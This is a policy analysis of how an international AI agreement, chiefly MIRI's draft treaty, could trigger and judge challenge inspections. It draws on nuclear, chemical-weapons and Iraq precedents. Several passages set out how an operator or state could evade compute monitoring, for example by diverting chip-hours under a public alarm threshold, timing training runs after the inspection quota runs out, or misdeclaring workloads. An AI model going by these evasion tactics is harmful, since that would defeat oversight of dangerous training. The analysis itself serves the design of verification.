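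Floyd's two statements are compatible, because a sensor can record a tremor without showing that it was a nuclear test. But each government could quote the statement that suited it, with China citing the absence of any event resembling a test and the United States citing the two tremors.

### What an inspection might have settled

The treaty has procedures for disputes of this kind, but nobody could use them because it was not in force. It will take effect only after 44 named states ratify it, and nine have not, including the United States and China. There was no council to receive a request, and China had no legal duty to answer within 72 hours or admit inspectors.

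If the treaty had been in force, the United States would have had to persuade 30 governments with a weak signal from one station and whatever intelligence it was willing to show them. Some might have approved an inspection because the evidence was unclear, since inspections are meant to clear up doubt. Many others would probably have abstained. But the council would have had little reason to call the request frivolous, because an independent seismologist found the signal consistent with an explosion.

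Choosing where to look would also have been difficult. The CTBTO's coordinates for the two tremors are about 59 kilometres apart. An inspection area may not extend more than 50 kilometres in any direction, and no state has to accept two inspections at once. Unless better analysis had moved the estimates closer together, the accuser would have had to pick one tremor to inspect.

A prompt inspection might still have been useful. Chalmers and Wingo report that inspectors would very probably find evidence of an explosion larger than about 100 tons. Inspectors could therefore have checked for a test of a few hundred tons, which the sensor network can miss. But the United States made its accusation more than five and a half years after the event. Two of the gases that monitors look for after a nuclear explosion, xenon-133 (with a half-life of about five days) and argon-37 (about 35 days), would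 have decayed away by 2026. Inspectors would have had to rely on longer-lasting traces, perhaps by drilling.

Scientists can still re-examine the old recordings. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) applied a technique that compares seismic wave shapes and can detect events too weak for routine processing. Kitov sets out three possibilities: the event was too small for the network to detect, the data centre missed it, or nothing happened. Rombach and Wirth also treat the accusation as unconfirmed in their German study, *Sprengstoff für die internationale Sicherheit*.

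On 30 September 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives underground to learn more about detecting low-yield nuclear explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to the kind of testing that Washington says China carries out. The experiment may help analysts interpret faint signals, but it cannot show what happened at Lop Nur in 2020.

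Two years before the dispute, Chalmers and Wingo had proposed that nuclear-armed states open their test sites to voluntary visits. China could invite foreign experts to Lop Nur without waiting for the treaty to enter into force or for a council vote. It would probably ask for similar access to the American site in Nevada.

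## Who could start an inspection under an AI agreement

Under the chemical weapons and test ban treaties, councils of 41 and 51 states decide whether to inspect. The two versions of MIRI's draft AI agreement have much smaller councils. In the version published with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a majority of a 15-member council can order a challenge inspection. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the council initially consists of the United States and China and acts only by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of itself.

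### A council of fifteen or a council of two

Under the book's *Article III*, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council each have a seat on the Executive Council, and other countries are elected to the remaining ten. No member has a veto, and nothing bars the accuser or the accused from voting. Under *Article X*, an inspection needs the approval of "a majority of the Executive Council", which presumably means eight of the fifteen members. If it meant a majority of those present, six votes would be enough at a meeting of ten, the smallest the rules allow.

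The Security Council has the same mix of members, so its 2022 vote on Russia's complaint roughly shows how this rule might work. Russia's draft won two votes, six fewer than this rule would require, so the rule would probably stop an accuser with little support. But ten members abstained. If the elected members of an AI council did the same, honest requests would also fail, because the permanent members have only five of the eight votes needed.

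Under the majority rule, even the United States or China would have to admit inspectors if eight members agreed. Eight hostile members could repeatedly send inspectors into a rival's laboratories, so both countries may be unwilling to join on those terms. Scher and colleagues expect powerful states to join only if the agreement serves their security and economic interests. They argue that a two-member council reflects where power over AI lies and can adapt quickly. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that the two countries may remain the council's only members.

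The consensus rule protects the United States and China, but no other member, from harassment and from spying under cover of an inspection. The two could together order an inspection in India, which could at most take part in the discussion, but India could not get one in the United States without US agreement. Scher and colleagues call challenge inspections critical because, without a credible threat of detection, states may fear that their rivals will cheat. Yet their voting rule removes much of that threat for the two countries best able to build superintelligence. Challenge inspections matter most for data centres that those countries hide, since inspectors would already be present at the ones they declare.

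An accused power might agree to an inspection to clear its name, or to get an inspection of the other side in return. Refusing would make it look somewhat more guilty. Suppose an observer puts the chance of a violation at 10 percent, and expects an innocent government to refuse 40 percent of requests and a guilty one to refuse 90 percent. A refusal would then raise the observer's estimate to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.36), or 20 percent, so four out of five refusals would come from innocent governments.

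If an honest accuser's request for an inspection were vetoed, it could still use its own intelligence services, and the draft would let it impose sanctions or, as a last resort, use force. A veto could therefore push a dispute towards more dangerous measures. Barring the accused from voting, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, would not work on a council of two, because the accuser would then decide alone. The agreement would need either council members from outside the dispute or a right for each side to some inspections without a vote.

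### Credible information and 24 hours' notice

Both versions allow an inspection only "upon credible information about dangerous AI activities", but neither defines "credible" or lists what a request must contain, so the council decides case by case. Under the consensus rule, the United States or China would therefore judge the evidence against itself.

The technical body would have an Information Consolidation division, which would collect reports from whistleblowers as well as states. Its analysis could lead the council to consider an inspection, so a small country would not have to accuse a large one. Whistleblowers could report anonymously, which would protect an employee of a secret laboratory but would also let an intelligence service plant a false tip.

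Once the council calls for an inspection, the host must open the site within 24 hours, compared with up to five days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Officials may search people as well as vehicles leaving the site. But data can also leave over the site's network, which neither version requires it to disconnect. A one-terabyte file, large enough to hold many AI models, takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit connection. Neither version sets a deadline for the council's decision, and an accused state with a council seat would learn of the request while the council was still discussing it. An operator's duty to preserve its records should therefore begin when its government learns of the request.

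The inspected state and the accuser must both accept the inspectors. The technical body would help prepare lists of approved inspectors in advance, but neither version explains what happens if a state rejects every name.

### Twenty inspections a year

Both versions allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one member's territory. The council could change this limit, by majority in the book's version and by consensus in the other. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no such limit, so in principle an accuser could keep a rival busy with one request after another.

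New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, gave each side a yearly quota of inspections that it could use without a vote and without alleging a violation. According to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012), each side could carry out 18 inspections a year, ten at sites with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. At sites with deployed weapons, inspectors could pick one missile at short notice and count its warheads, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains. Both sides used all 18 in the first year, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. By October of the second year, the United States had used 14 and Russia 12, according to *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*.

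A quota of this kind discourages abuse without anyone having to judge an accuser's motives, but only if it limits how many inspections each accuser can request. A government that uses an inspection to embarrass its rival then has one fewer for a site it really suspects. MIRI's limit applies to the territory being inspected, whoever makes the request, so one abusive accuser could use up inspections that others needed. An ally of a violator could do the same by requesting visits to sites where there was nothing to find. Under the consensus rule, China could approve 20 visits to harmless Chinese sites and refuse all others.

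MIRI's limit also doesn't vary with a country's size. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that the earlier START I treaty allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year, and that New START needed fewer because Russia had fewer sites and each visit covered more. Twenty inspections might cover every large data centre in a small country but only a fraction of those in the United States.

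An accuser with more suspected sites than inspections has to choose which sites to inspect. If American intelligence had a list of 60 equally suspicious Chinese sites, one of which hid a training run, 20 inspections would give the United States a one-in-three chance of finding the run. China could halve that chance by making 60 ordinary sites look just as suspicious, perhaps with extra guards and power lines.

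A violator could also wait until the year's inspections ran out. A cluster of 1,000 H100s can exceed the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 30 days. If inspectors made their last permitted visit in November, the violator could complete a run that large in December. The accuser would therefore have to save some inspections for the end of the year, which would leave fewer for earlier months and make cheating easier then.

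### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union argued over an annual quota of inspections in 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a few inspections a year would have had to cover a larger number of ambiguous tremors. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three. President John F. Kennedy and British prime minister Harold Macmillan wanted seven, down from about twenty, according to their joint letter in the State Department's *276. Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963).

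Daley points out that neither number came from seismology. Each reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept. Even Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

The two sides also disagreed about what to settle first. Khrushchev wanted to agree on the number of inspections first and expected the rest to follow easily. Kennedy and Macmillan wanted to know how the inspections would work before they agreed on a number. Their order makes more sense, because seven inspections where the host decides where inspectors may go could be worth less than three with full access.

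In their letter, Kennedy and Macmillan took up neutral countries' idea of an inspection quota covering several years. A newspaper report from that April, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, gave an unconfirmed figure of 30 inspections over seven years. Such a quota would have let the accuser make ten visits in a year with suspicious events and none in a quiet year. But if it made ten every year, it would have used up the quota in three years, and the other side could then have tested with little fear of inspection for the next four.

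Khrushchev withdrew his offer on 15 July and refused all inspections, according to the State Department's *338. Editorial Note*. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

MIRI's figure of 20 could cause a similar dispute. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the introduction to the book's version, describes many of its numbers as guesses that need further study.

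### Alarms that need no accuser

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, Alva Myrdal Centre, Uppsala University, June 2026) proposes inspections that need no accuser. A global network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with readings that operators submitted voluntarily. An anomaly in the data would automatically trigger an inspection.

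One argument for letting automatic alarms trigger inspections is that states do not request challenge inspections when a violator has a powerful protector. The history of the Chemical Weapons Convention only partly supports this, since its members did not request inspections of unprotected states either. But automatic alarms would also ease governments' fear of finding nothing and their reluctance to reveal intelligence, because no government would have to risk its reputation or its sources to start an inspection.

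Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the calibration of these alarms to later work. The earlier example of unexplained chip-hours shows how hard calibration could be. In that example, honest operators leave an average of 10 percent of chip-hours unexplained and cheats leave 20 percent, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The table applies those figures to monthly checks of 1,000 honest data centres.

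| Alarm goes off above | False alarms a year at the 1,000 honest sites | Chance of catching a month-long violation |
|---|---|---|
| 15% unexplained | about 1,900 | 84% |
| 20% | about 270 | 50% |
| 22.5% | about 75 | 31% |
| 25% | about 16 | 16% |
| 28.8% | about 1 | 4% |

At 22.5 percent, the alarm would trigger inspections of about 75 honest sites a year and miss more than two-thirds of month-long violations. If half the sites were in the United States and half in China, each country would face about 37 false alarms a year, nearly twice the number of inspections MIRI's draft allows. Better records would help more than any change to the alarm's threshold. If they reduced the standard deviation to 2.5 points, an alarm at 17.5 percent would produce about 16 false alarms a year and catch 84 percent of violations.

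An alarm could also lead to milder checks before a full inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest that monitors could temporarily increase random sampling in a suspicious area. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that inspectors might examine only randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment. If such checks cleared nine out of ten false alarms, only seven or eight out of 75 would still lead to full inspections. That would save a good deal of effort, since *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that physical inspections are labour-intensive.

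### Who sets the alarm

Governments would fight over the alarm's settings much as they fought over whether to allow three inspections or seven. If the United States and China could each veto a setting, as they can veto the technical body's other decisions in Scher and colleagues' draft, either could hold out for one too lax to catch anything. Under majority rule, a bloc could choose the setting that hurt its rival most. An alarm based on unexplained chip-hours would go off more often in countries with unreliable or inefficient hardware, and one based on chip exports would mainly affect countries that import their chips.

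Governments could also manipulate the data. An exporting country could misreport its shipments so that 5,000 of a rival's chips appeared to be missing. The rival would then face a pretextual accusation with no visible accuser, which might be harder to answer than an open charge. A violator could also hide a violation by leaving a secret site out of its power data or withholding voluntary readings.

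If the alarm's settings were public and it went off only when more than 25 percent of a site's computation was unexplained, an operator that normally left 10 percent unexplained could divert another 15 percent to a secret run. At 40 percent utilisation, the run would reach 10^24 FLOP in about six and a half months on a site with 1,000 H100s, but in about 20 days on one with 10,000. Basing the alarm on the number of unexplained operations, not their share, would remove this advantage for large sites, but it would also cause more false alarms there. Keeping the settings secret would make evasion harder, but nobody outside the monitoring body could then check that it treated countries equally.

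Even so, arguing about the alarm's general setting is better than arguing about a particular accusation. Governments would choose the setting before they knew which sites would trigger the alarm, and it would apply to their own sites as well as their rivals'. To keep that advantage, changes to the setting should take effect only after a delay and should not apply to past alarms. A trial year in which alarms had no consequences would also give the parties a measured false-alarm rate to argue about.

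The agreement could then treat alarms and accusations differently, much as Australia proposed in the test ban talks. An alarm based on shared data would lead to an inspection unless the council stopped it, while a request based on secret intelligence would need the council's approval. If the council had only two members, stopping an inspection would have to require both votes, because otherwise the accused state could block it alone. States would also need to keep their right to request inspections, because a well-hidden data centre might never set off an alarm.

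## Independent technical panels

Whether a government or an automatic alarm starts an inspection, somebody has to say what the inspectors found. If the accuser or its allies do this, other states will doubt the answer. Many agreements therefore give the job to experts who are supposed to be independent of the governments in the dispute. How independent they are depends on:

- who appoints, pays and can dismiss them
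- who sets the question they answer
- who controls their access to sites, samples and records
- who can end their mandate or cut off their budget

A government that controls only one part of a panel's process can still influence the result. It can pick friendly experts, set a question that leaves out its own conduct, keep inspectors away from a site, or wait for their mandate to run out.

Even a suspicion of influence weakens a finding. Suppose an honest panel is as reliable as the careful state in the first section's example, whose accusation raised an observer's estimate of a violation from 10 percent to 64 percent. If the observer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the accuser controls the panel and would make it report a violation whatever it found, the panel's report raises the estimate from 10 percent to only 28 percent.

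### Separating the facts from the decision

Under Russia's 2022 draft resolution on biological weapons, the accuser and the accused would both have been among the investigators. With a technical panel, experts report what happened, and governments then decide whether it broke the agreement and what to do about it.

An independent technical panel makes a pretextual accusation harder to sustain, because the accuser no longer chooses which evidence other states see. If the panel finds nothing, the accuser has to drop the charge or explain why the experts are wrong, and its allies can accept the panel's report without calling the accuser a liar. Honest accusers also benefit, because friends of the accused state can accept the panel's findings and still oppose sanctions, so they have less reason to dispute the findings.

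Separating technical findings from political judgments is harder for AI than for chemical weapons. As Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, an inspector looking for sarin asks whether a substance is present, but an AI inspector may have to ask whether a capability is dangerous. A panel could report that a training run used 1.03 × 10^24 operations, give or take 15 percent, and leave the judgment to the council. But it could not say as a matter of fact whether a new training method would "significantly increase" a model's capabilities, which is the test in MIRI's draft. The council could instead ask the panel something measurable, such as how much computation the method saves on an agreed set of tasks.

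### Who inspects whom

Rival states have often inspected each other without neutral experts. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched the lorries leave. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University keeps a database of arms control agreements that covers 99 verification mechanisms from 1959 to 2015. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, sorts the mechanisms by type of inspector.

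| Who inspects | Agreements between two states | Agreements among more states |
|---|---|---|
| States inspect each other | 58 (95%) | 20 (53%) |
| An institution inspects | 3 (5%) | 18 (47%) |
| Total mechanisms | 61 | 38 |

About ten of the 18 institutional mechanisms in the right-hand column use a body that the treaty created, and eight use an existing outside body. Institutions conduct nine of the 13 challenge verifications in the database, although they run only about a fifth of all the mechanisms.

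Andersson Sundén and colleagues offer two explanations for the pattern. A neutral secretariat spares a large membership from organising mutual inspections, and its findings are harder to dismiss as political. The first explanation may be enough on its own. If each of 100 members inspected every other member, they would need 9,900 separate arrangements, while two states need only two.

The database counts arrangements but does not show whether institutional inspectors were fairer or more accurate, or whether accused states accepted their findings. One treaty can contribute several mechanisms, and a mechanism may never have been used, like the challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The figures come from a two-day research event, and the two teams disagree about whether the database covers 31 agreements or 33.

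The teams also draw different lessons for AI. Chennery and colleagues would start with bilateral oversight of AI laboratories by governments and build an international inspectorate over the longer term. Andersson Sundén and colleagues envisage a treaty with many members and want a new organisation modelled on the OPCW. MIRI's draft fits neither historical pattern well, because the treaty is meant to have worldwide membership but gives two members a leading role in inspecting the others.

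### A mandate that one state could end

In 2015 the Security Council unanimously created a UN-OPCW Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria, according to UN News' *Security Council fails to extend mandate of panel*. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe* reports that Russia supported the mechanism at first but rejected its findings after it blamed the Syrian government, Russia's ally. The mechanism also blamed the Islamic State group for other attacks.

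The Joint Investigative Mechanism's mandate was due to expire on 17 November 2017, and the Security Council voted on four proposals to extend it. The United Nations reported the first vote in *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*, the next two in *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Draft Resolutions on Extending Mandate* and the last in *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism* (2017).

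| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October | American draft, one year | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 November | Revised American draft, one year | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 November | Russian draft with changes to the investigation | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 17 November | Japanese draft, 30 days | 12 | 2 | 1 |

Russia vetoed the American and Japanese drafts. It objected that investigators had not visited the sites of attacks and lacked a full chain of custody, the record of who held each piece of evidence from its collection onwards. Egypt and China also wanted site visits, and Ethiopia had doubts about the mechanism's latest conclusions but voted to renew its mandate. China's representative said the mechanism had explained that it could not visit the sites because of security and the time that had passed.

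Japan's draft would have kept the mechanism running and given the UN secretary-general 20 days to propose changes to its structure and methods. Russia vetoed the draft, which suggests that it cared about more than methodology. But its ambassador said he had told the Council in advance that he could not support a short extension that left the mechanism's flaws in place.

Egypt's representative argued that the Security Council should separate the renewal of the mandate from its view of the mechanism's reports. An AI agreement could do this by letting a panel's mandate continue until the council votes to end it. Under that rule, Russia would have needed nine votes and no veto from the United States, Britain or France to end the mechanism's mandate. Its own draft received only four votes. The rule would also protect a biased panel. Members would therefore need to review the panel's methods regularly,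 without interrupting a case under way.

### Naming the attacker without a veto

After the mechanism closed, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention turned to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. In 2018, by a divided vote, they directed its secretariat to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, and the secretariat set up the Investigation and Identification Team. Russia argued that the convention gave the OPCW no such power and that only the Security Council could grant it. The team later held the Syrian air force responsible for several attacks, including the Douma attack, and Syria and Russia rejected its conclusions.

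The majority vote prevented any single state from vetoing the investigation, but it let the losing side say that it had never agreed to be judged this way. An AI agreement could avoid that complaint by giving its panel the power to name violators from the outset, so that every state would accept this power when it joined, before it knew who would be accused.

After the OPCW's fact-finding mission reported on Douma in 2019, leaked documents showed that some of the organisation's inspectors disagreed with the findings. One inspector argued in an engineering assessment that someone had probably placed the gas cylinders by hand, which would suggest that a Syrian helicopter had not dropped them. Other leaked documents contained complaints about managers' edits to an earlier report. Russia and Syria cited the leaks as proof that the OPCW had suppressed evidence.

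The OPCW investigated the leaks and concluded that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality. It said one had never belonged to the mission and the other had left before the mission did most of its analysis. Its director-general stood by the report. The OPCW's response gave reasons to trust the mission over the two men but did not rebut their technical arguments. The Investigation and Identification Team later examined the origin of the cylinders in detail and concluded that a helicopter had dropped them.

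A panel could make leaks of this kind less damaging by publishing serious technical disagreements in an annex, together with the majority's reply. Governments would then hear about the disagreement from the panel and could compare the arguments. But an accused state with a sympathetic expert on the panel could use the annex to make the panel's conclusions seem doubtful. The panel should therefore require dissenters to give data and calculations that other experts can check.

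### Inspectors and spies in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council set up the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to oversee the destruction of Iraq's banned weapons. Many of its inspectors were on loan from governments that continued to pay them. The commission also depended on those governments for intelligence and equipment, including devices for listening to Iraqi communications to learn how Iraq was hiding its weapons.

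American newspapers later reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to spy on Iraq for its own purposes, and American officials confirmed parts of the story. The commission's chairman denied that it had spied for any government. For years, Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying. The accusation suited the Iraqi government, which was obstructing inspections, but it was at least partly true.

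The Security Council later replaced UNSCOM with a commission that hired its inspectors as UN staff. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments about where to look but insisted on giving them no secrets in return. This reduced governments' incentive to share what they knew, but also an inspected state's incentive to keep inspectors out.

### The technical body in MIRI's draft

Scher and colleagues propose almost the opposite. Under their draft, inspectors are supposed to pass on only information relevant to the agreement, but the technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, including inspection results, and may not filter or withhold anything. After an inspection in India, for example, both governments would receive the results.

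Scher and colleagues think that both powers will insist on checking compliance for themselves. They are probably right, but a country with valuable AI laboratories would have a strong reason to suspect an accusation from either power. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that all sides have checked and that can run computations without exposing the underlying data. The technical body could reduce suspicion by building on this idea: it could keep an operator's records there, compare them with the operator's declaration and release only the result.

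As the initial members of the executive council, the United States and China would also appoint the technical body's head for a four-year term, renewable once, and pay for its regular budget. Because the council acts by consensus, neither could dismiss the head alone, but either could block a second term, which gives the head a reason to avoid offending them. A single longer term would remove that incentive. Either country could also refuse to approve a budget, which would shut the body down much as Russia shut down the Syrian investigation, unless the agreement automatically extended the previous year's budget.

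The draft also does not fully separate facts from politics. The council can ask the technical body to compile documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution, but the council itself decides whether a violation occurred. The draft would be safer if it exempted factual reports from the veto each council member has over the technical body's decisions. China could still block a penalty against itself, but could not stop inspectors from reporting how many chips they had found.

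### Inspectors whom both sides accept

MIRI's draft requires both the accuser and the accused to accept the inspectors, which protects the accused from a hostile team. The rule also makes it harder for the accuser to call the inspectors biased if they find nothing. But experts who want to be chosen again might avoid firm conclusions so that no government rejects them.

Choosing inspectors partly by lot would weaken that incentive and prevent a state from rejecting everyone. Suppose the members agreed on a list of 40 experts before any dispute. The accuser and the accused could each strike out ten, and the technical body would draw a team of six from the 20 or more names left.

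Finding 40 suitable people may be difficult. In a dispute between the United States and China, a rule like the Chemical Weapons Convention's would keep both countries' nationals off the team, which would exclude a large share of the world's AI experts. The two countries hold about 90 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to a July 2026 report by a UN scientific panel, summarised in The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The panel also found that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models. A mixed team of one American, one Chinese and four people from other countries might be a better compromise, provided that neither the American nor the Chinese member could block its report.

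Pay is another obstacle. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that inspectors at the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Even an engineer at the bottom of that range would take a pay cut of at least 74 percent to become an inspector. The OPCW also limits most staff to seven years, so it already loses experienced people. The limit keeps inspectors from becoming entrenched, but they must soon look for another job. AI companies would be the obvious employers, and inspectors may be reluctant to accuse a company they hope to join of hiding a training run.

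Higher pay would be affordable. A hundred inspectors, about as many as the OPCW has, would cost $50 million a year at $500,000 each, compared with $13 million at $130,000. The agreement could attach conditions to the higher salary, such as a two-year ban on working for any company the inspector had examined. It could also bar experts from cases involving a former employer or one of its competitors, since a company may gain if inspectors shut down a rival's data centre.

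### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which wrote the July report, is the closest thing to a global technical body on AI. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel assesses existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI and publishes a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It may also write shorter briefs on subjects it chooses. Its mandate excludes military AI and gives it no power to inspect a data centre, demand a company's records or judge whether a state has kept an agreement.

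The appointment rules are fairly strong. The 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years, must disclose conflicts of interest and may not be UN employees. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. AP (2026) reported that the secretary-general recommended them from over 2,600 candidates after three UN bodies reviewed the applications. The General Assembly then appointed them by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026).

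These rules did not settle the argument about independence. The United States voted against the appointments and complained that the selection had not been transparent. Ukraine abstained because one of the members is Russian, even though he does not formally represent Russia. Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The requirement to disclose such ties does not remove them. They may be tolerable in a panel that summarises published research, because others can check its sources, but not in one that decides whether a member's employer broke a treaty.

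The General Assembly may also reconsider the panel's mandate during its session beginning in September 2027, before the members' terms end in February 2029. Support for the panel is already tied to other disputes. In November 2026, a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over American and European Union objections, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). This was apparently the Russian draft supporting the panel and a related UN dialogue, described in РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). The European Union had welcomed the panel in February, so it probably objected to the draft and not to the panel itself.

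The panel could still help with accusations without judging any. It could use one of its briefs to review research on how accurately outsiders can estimate the number of operations in a training run, or how quickly better methods reduce the computing a model needs. A government that later based an accusation on an extreme estimate would have to explain why it rejected the panel's range. But the United States opposes the panel and might not accept that range, so the parties to an AI agreement would probably need to adopt the figures themselves before a dispute began.

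## Corroboration and graded findings

Even a panel that every government trusts has to decide how much evidence it needs before finding that a state broke the agreement. A single alarm is rarely enough, because most monitored sites will be compliant and even a good test will wrongly flag some of them.

### Why one alarm proves little

Suppose an agreement covers 10,000 sites and 1 percent of them, or 100, are breaking it. A test catches 90 percent of violators and wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent sites. It therefore flags 90 violators and 495 innocent sites, so about 15 percent of the flagged sites (90 of 585) are violators.

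Many people would take a 5 percent false-alarm rate to mean that a flagged site is 95 percent likely to be violating the agreement. A government that wanted to accuse a rival could encourage this mistake without saying anything untrue.

If inspectors run a second test on the flagged sites, with the same error rates as the first but independent errors, it flags 81 of the 90 violators and about 25 of the 495 innocent sites. A site flagged by both tests is 77 percent likely to be a violator, and one also flagged by a third independent test is 98 percent likely. A site flagged by the first test but cleared by the second is only about 2 percent likely to be a violator.

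But a second report from the same original source adds no new evidence. An intelligence service might pass a tip to an ally, the ally might repeat it in an assessment, and a newspaper might quote both. The council would then have three documents, but the probability would still be 15 percent.

In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. He cited several informants, but the claim rested mostly on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted making it up.

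Investigators use the term "circular reporting" for reports that seem independent but come from the same source. The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, which investigated chemical attacks in Syria until 2017, looked for circular reporting and required independent sources for each significant element of a finding, according to its *Seventh report* (2017).

Partly related errors are harder to spot than plain repetition. For example, an inefficient training run might set off two different tests for the same innocent reason. The table shows how quickly such shared causes reduce the value of a second alarm as evidence.

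| Share of the first test's false alarms whose cause also sets off the second test | Chance that a site flagged twice is a violator |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 20% | 41% |
| 50% | 24% |

A more accurate second test does little to solve this. Even if it caught 99 percent of violators and had a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, not counting false alarms from the shared causes, the 41 percent in the table would rise only to 46 percent. A mediocre test whose errors were independent of the first test's would help more.

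Corroboration also lets some violators escape. One test catches 90 of the 100, but requiring two tests to agree catches 81, and requiring six to agree would catch only 53. An agreement should therefore ask for support from two or three independent sources rather than from every source.

### Which sources could fail together

Harack and colleagues observe that every tool for verifying compliance with AI rules is imperfect, so inspectors will often have to combine several. Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure properties such as power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Inspectors could also repeat part of a declared workload on computers that both sides trust and check whether the results match.

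| Source | What it could show | What could mislead inspectors | What might fail with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Which programs the chips ran | A chip maker that helps the operator | Repeated workloads, if inspectors use the same kind of chip |
| Power use | Roughly how hard the chips worked | Hidden cables, unmetered generators | Chip records, if the maker misstated the chips' performance |
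| Network data | What the chips sent one another | A workload disguised as another | Repeated workloads, if inspectors analyse both on the same compromised computers |
| Repeated workloads | Whether the declared program gives the declared result | Code or data written to deceive the check | Chip records and network data |
| Interviews | Contradictions between staff accounts and records | Staff who are loyal or afraid | Insiders |
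| Insiders | Secret projects and false declarations | Planted tips, or staff who know only part of a project | Interviews |

The technical sources are less independent than they look, because they may all depend on the same chip maker. Baker and colleagues point out that a chip maker could collude with an operator, especially if both are in the same country. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that prove their location by how quickly they respond to servers around the world. Anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location, and a weakness shared by thousands of chips could produce thousands of false records that agree with one another.

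The chip maker might also come from the accuser's country. China already suspects some Nvidia chips of allowing remote access. If records from Nvidia chips supported an American accusation, China would probably argue that American industry had produced the evidence. Readings from sensors that both governments had inspected would be better corroboration than more records from the same chips.

Some shared causes are innocent. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's observation that throughput varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day during Llama 3's training. Hot weather could therefore affect both the power readings and the rate of work. Rerunning a workload can also give a different result when nobody has cheated, because computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. Baker and colleagues think operators could make a trained model's output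 exactly repeatable, for instance by using whole-number arithmetic and recording every random choice.

Inspectors sometimes have to examine two readings together because each looks harmless alone. In an example from Baker and colleagues, one server can do either 100 operations of task A or 200 of task B, and a second server can do either 200 of A or 100 of B. Inspectors cannot tell from physical measurements which task each server performed. The operator claims that the first server did A and the second did B, for a total of 200 operations. In fact, the operator swapped the tasks and did 400, which leaves 200 for secret work. Each claim is plausible by itself, but no efficient operator would assign the two tasks as claimed.

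Interviews and whistleblowing both depend on a project's employees. Large AI projects tend to have hundreds of them, so someone might talk, but a government could restrict a secret project to loyal staff and tell each of them as little as possible, and then both sources would fail. It is harder to silence people who work for different employers. Baker and colleagues suggest that builders, chip suppliers and finance staff might all notice signs of an undeclared data centre. A supplier's invoice would corroborate an engineer's tip better than another engineer from the same laboratory would.

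Insiders can also lie for money or on behalf of an intelligence service. Baker and colleagues would discourage lying for money by paying rewards only when inspectors can independently confirm the allegation. A foreign agent would care less about the reward, but the need for confirmation would still limit the damage from a false allegation.

Two sources should therefore count as independent only if no single supplier, employer or government could have falsified both, and if inspectors have looked for an innocent cause that might explain both. For secret intelligence, the panel could ask each government in confidence whether its information came from another state. If a government refused to answer, the panel could treat its report and its allies' reports as one source.

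### The UN's rules for sanctions panels

The UN Security Council has faced similar evidence in its sanctions work. Its expert panels trace smuggled weapons and hidden money, often without access to the places where the evidence is. In December 2006, a Council working group sent it a report recommending evidence standards for these panels. The *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2006) made the report public.

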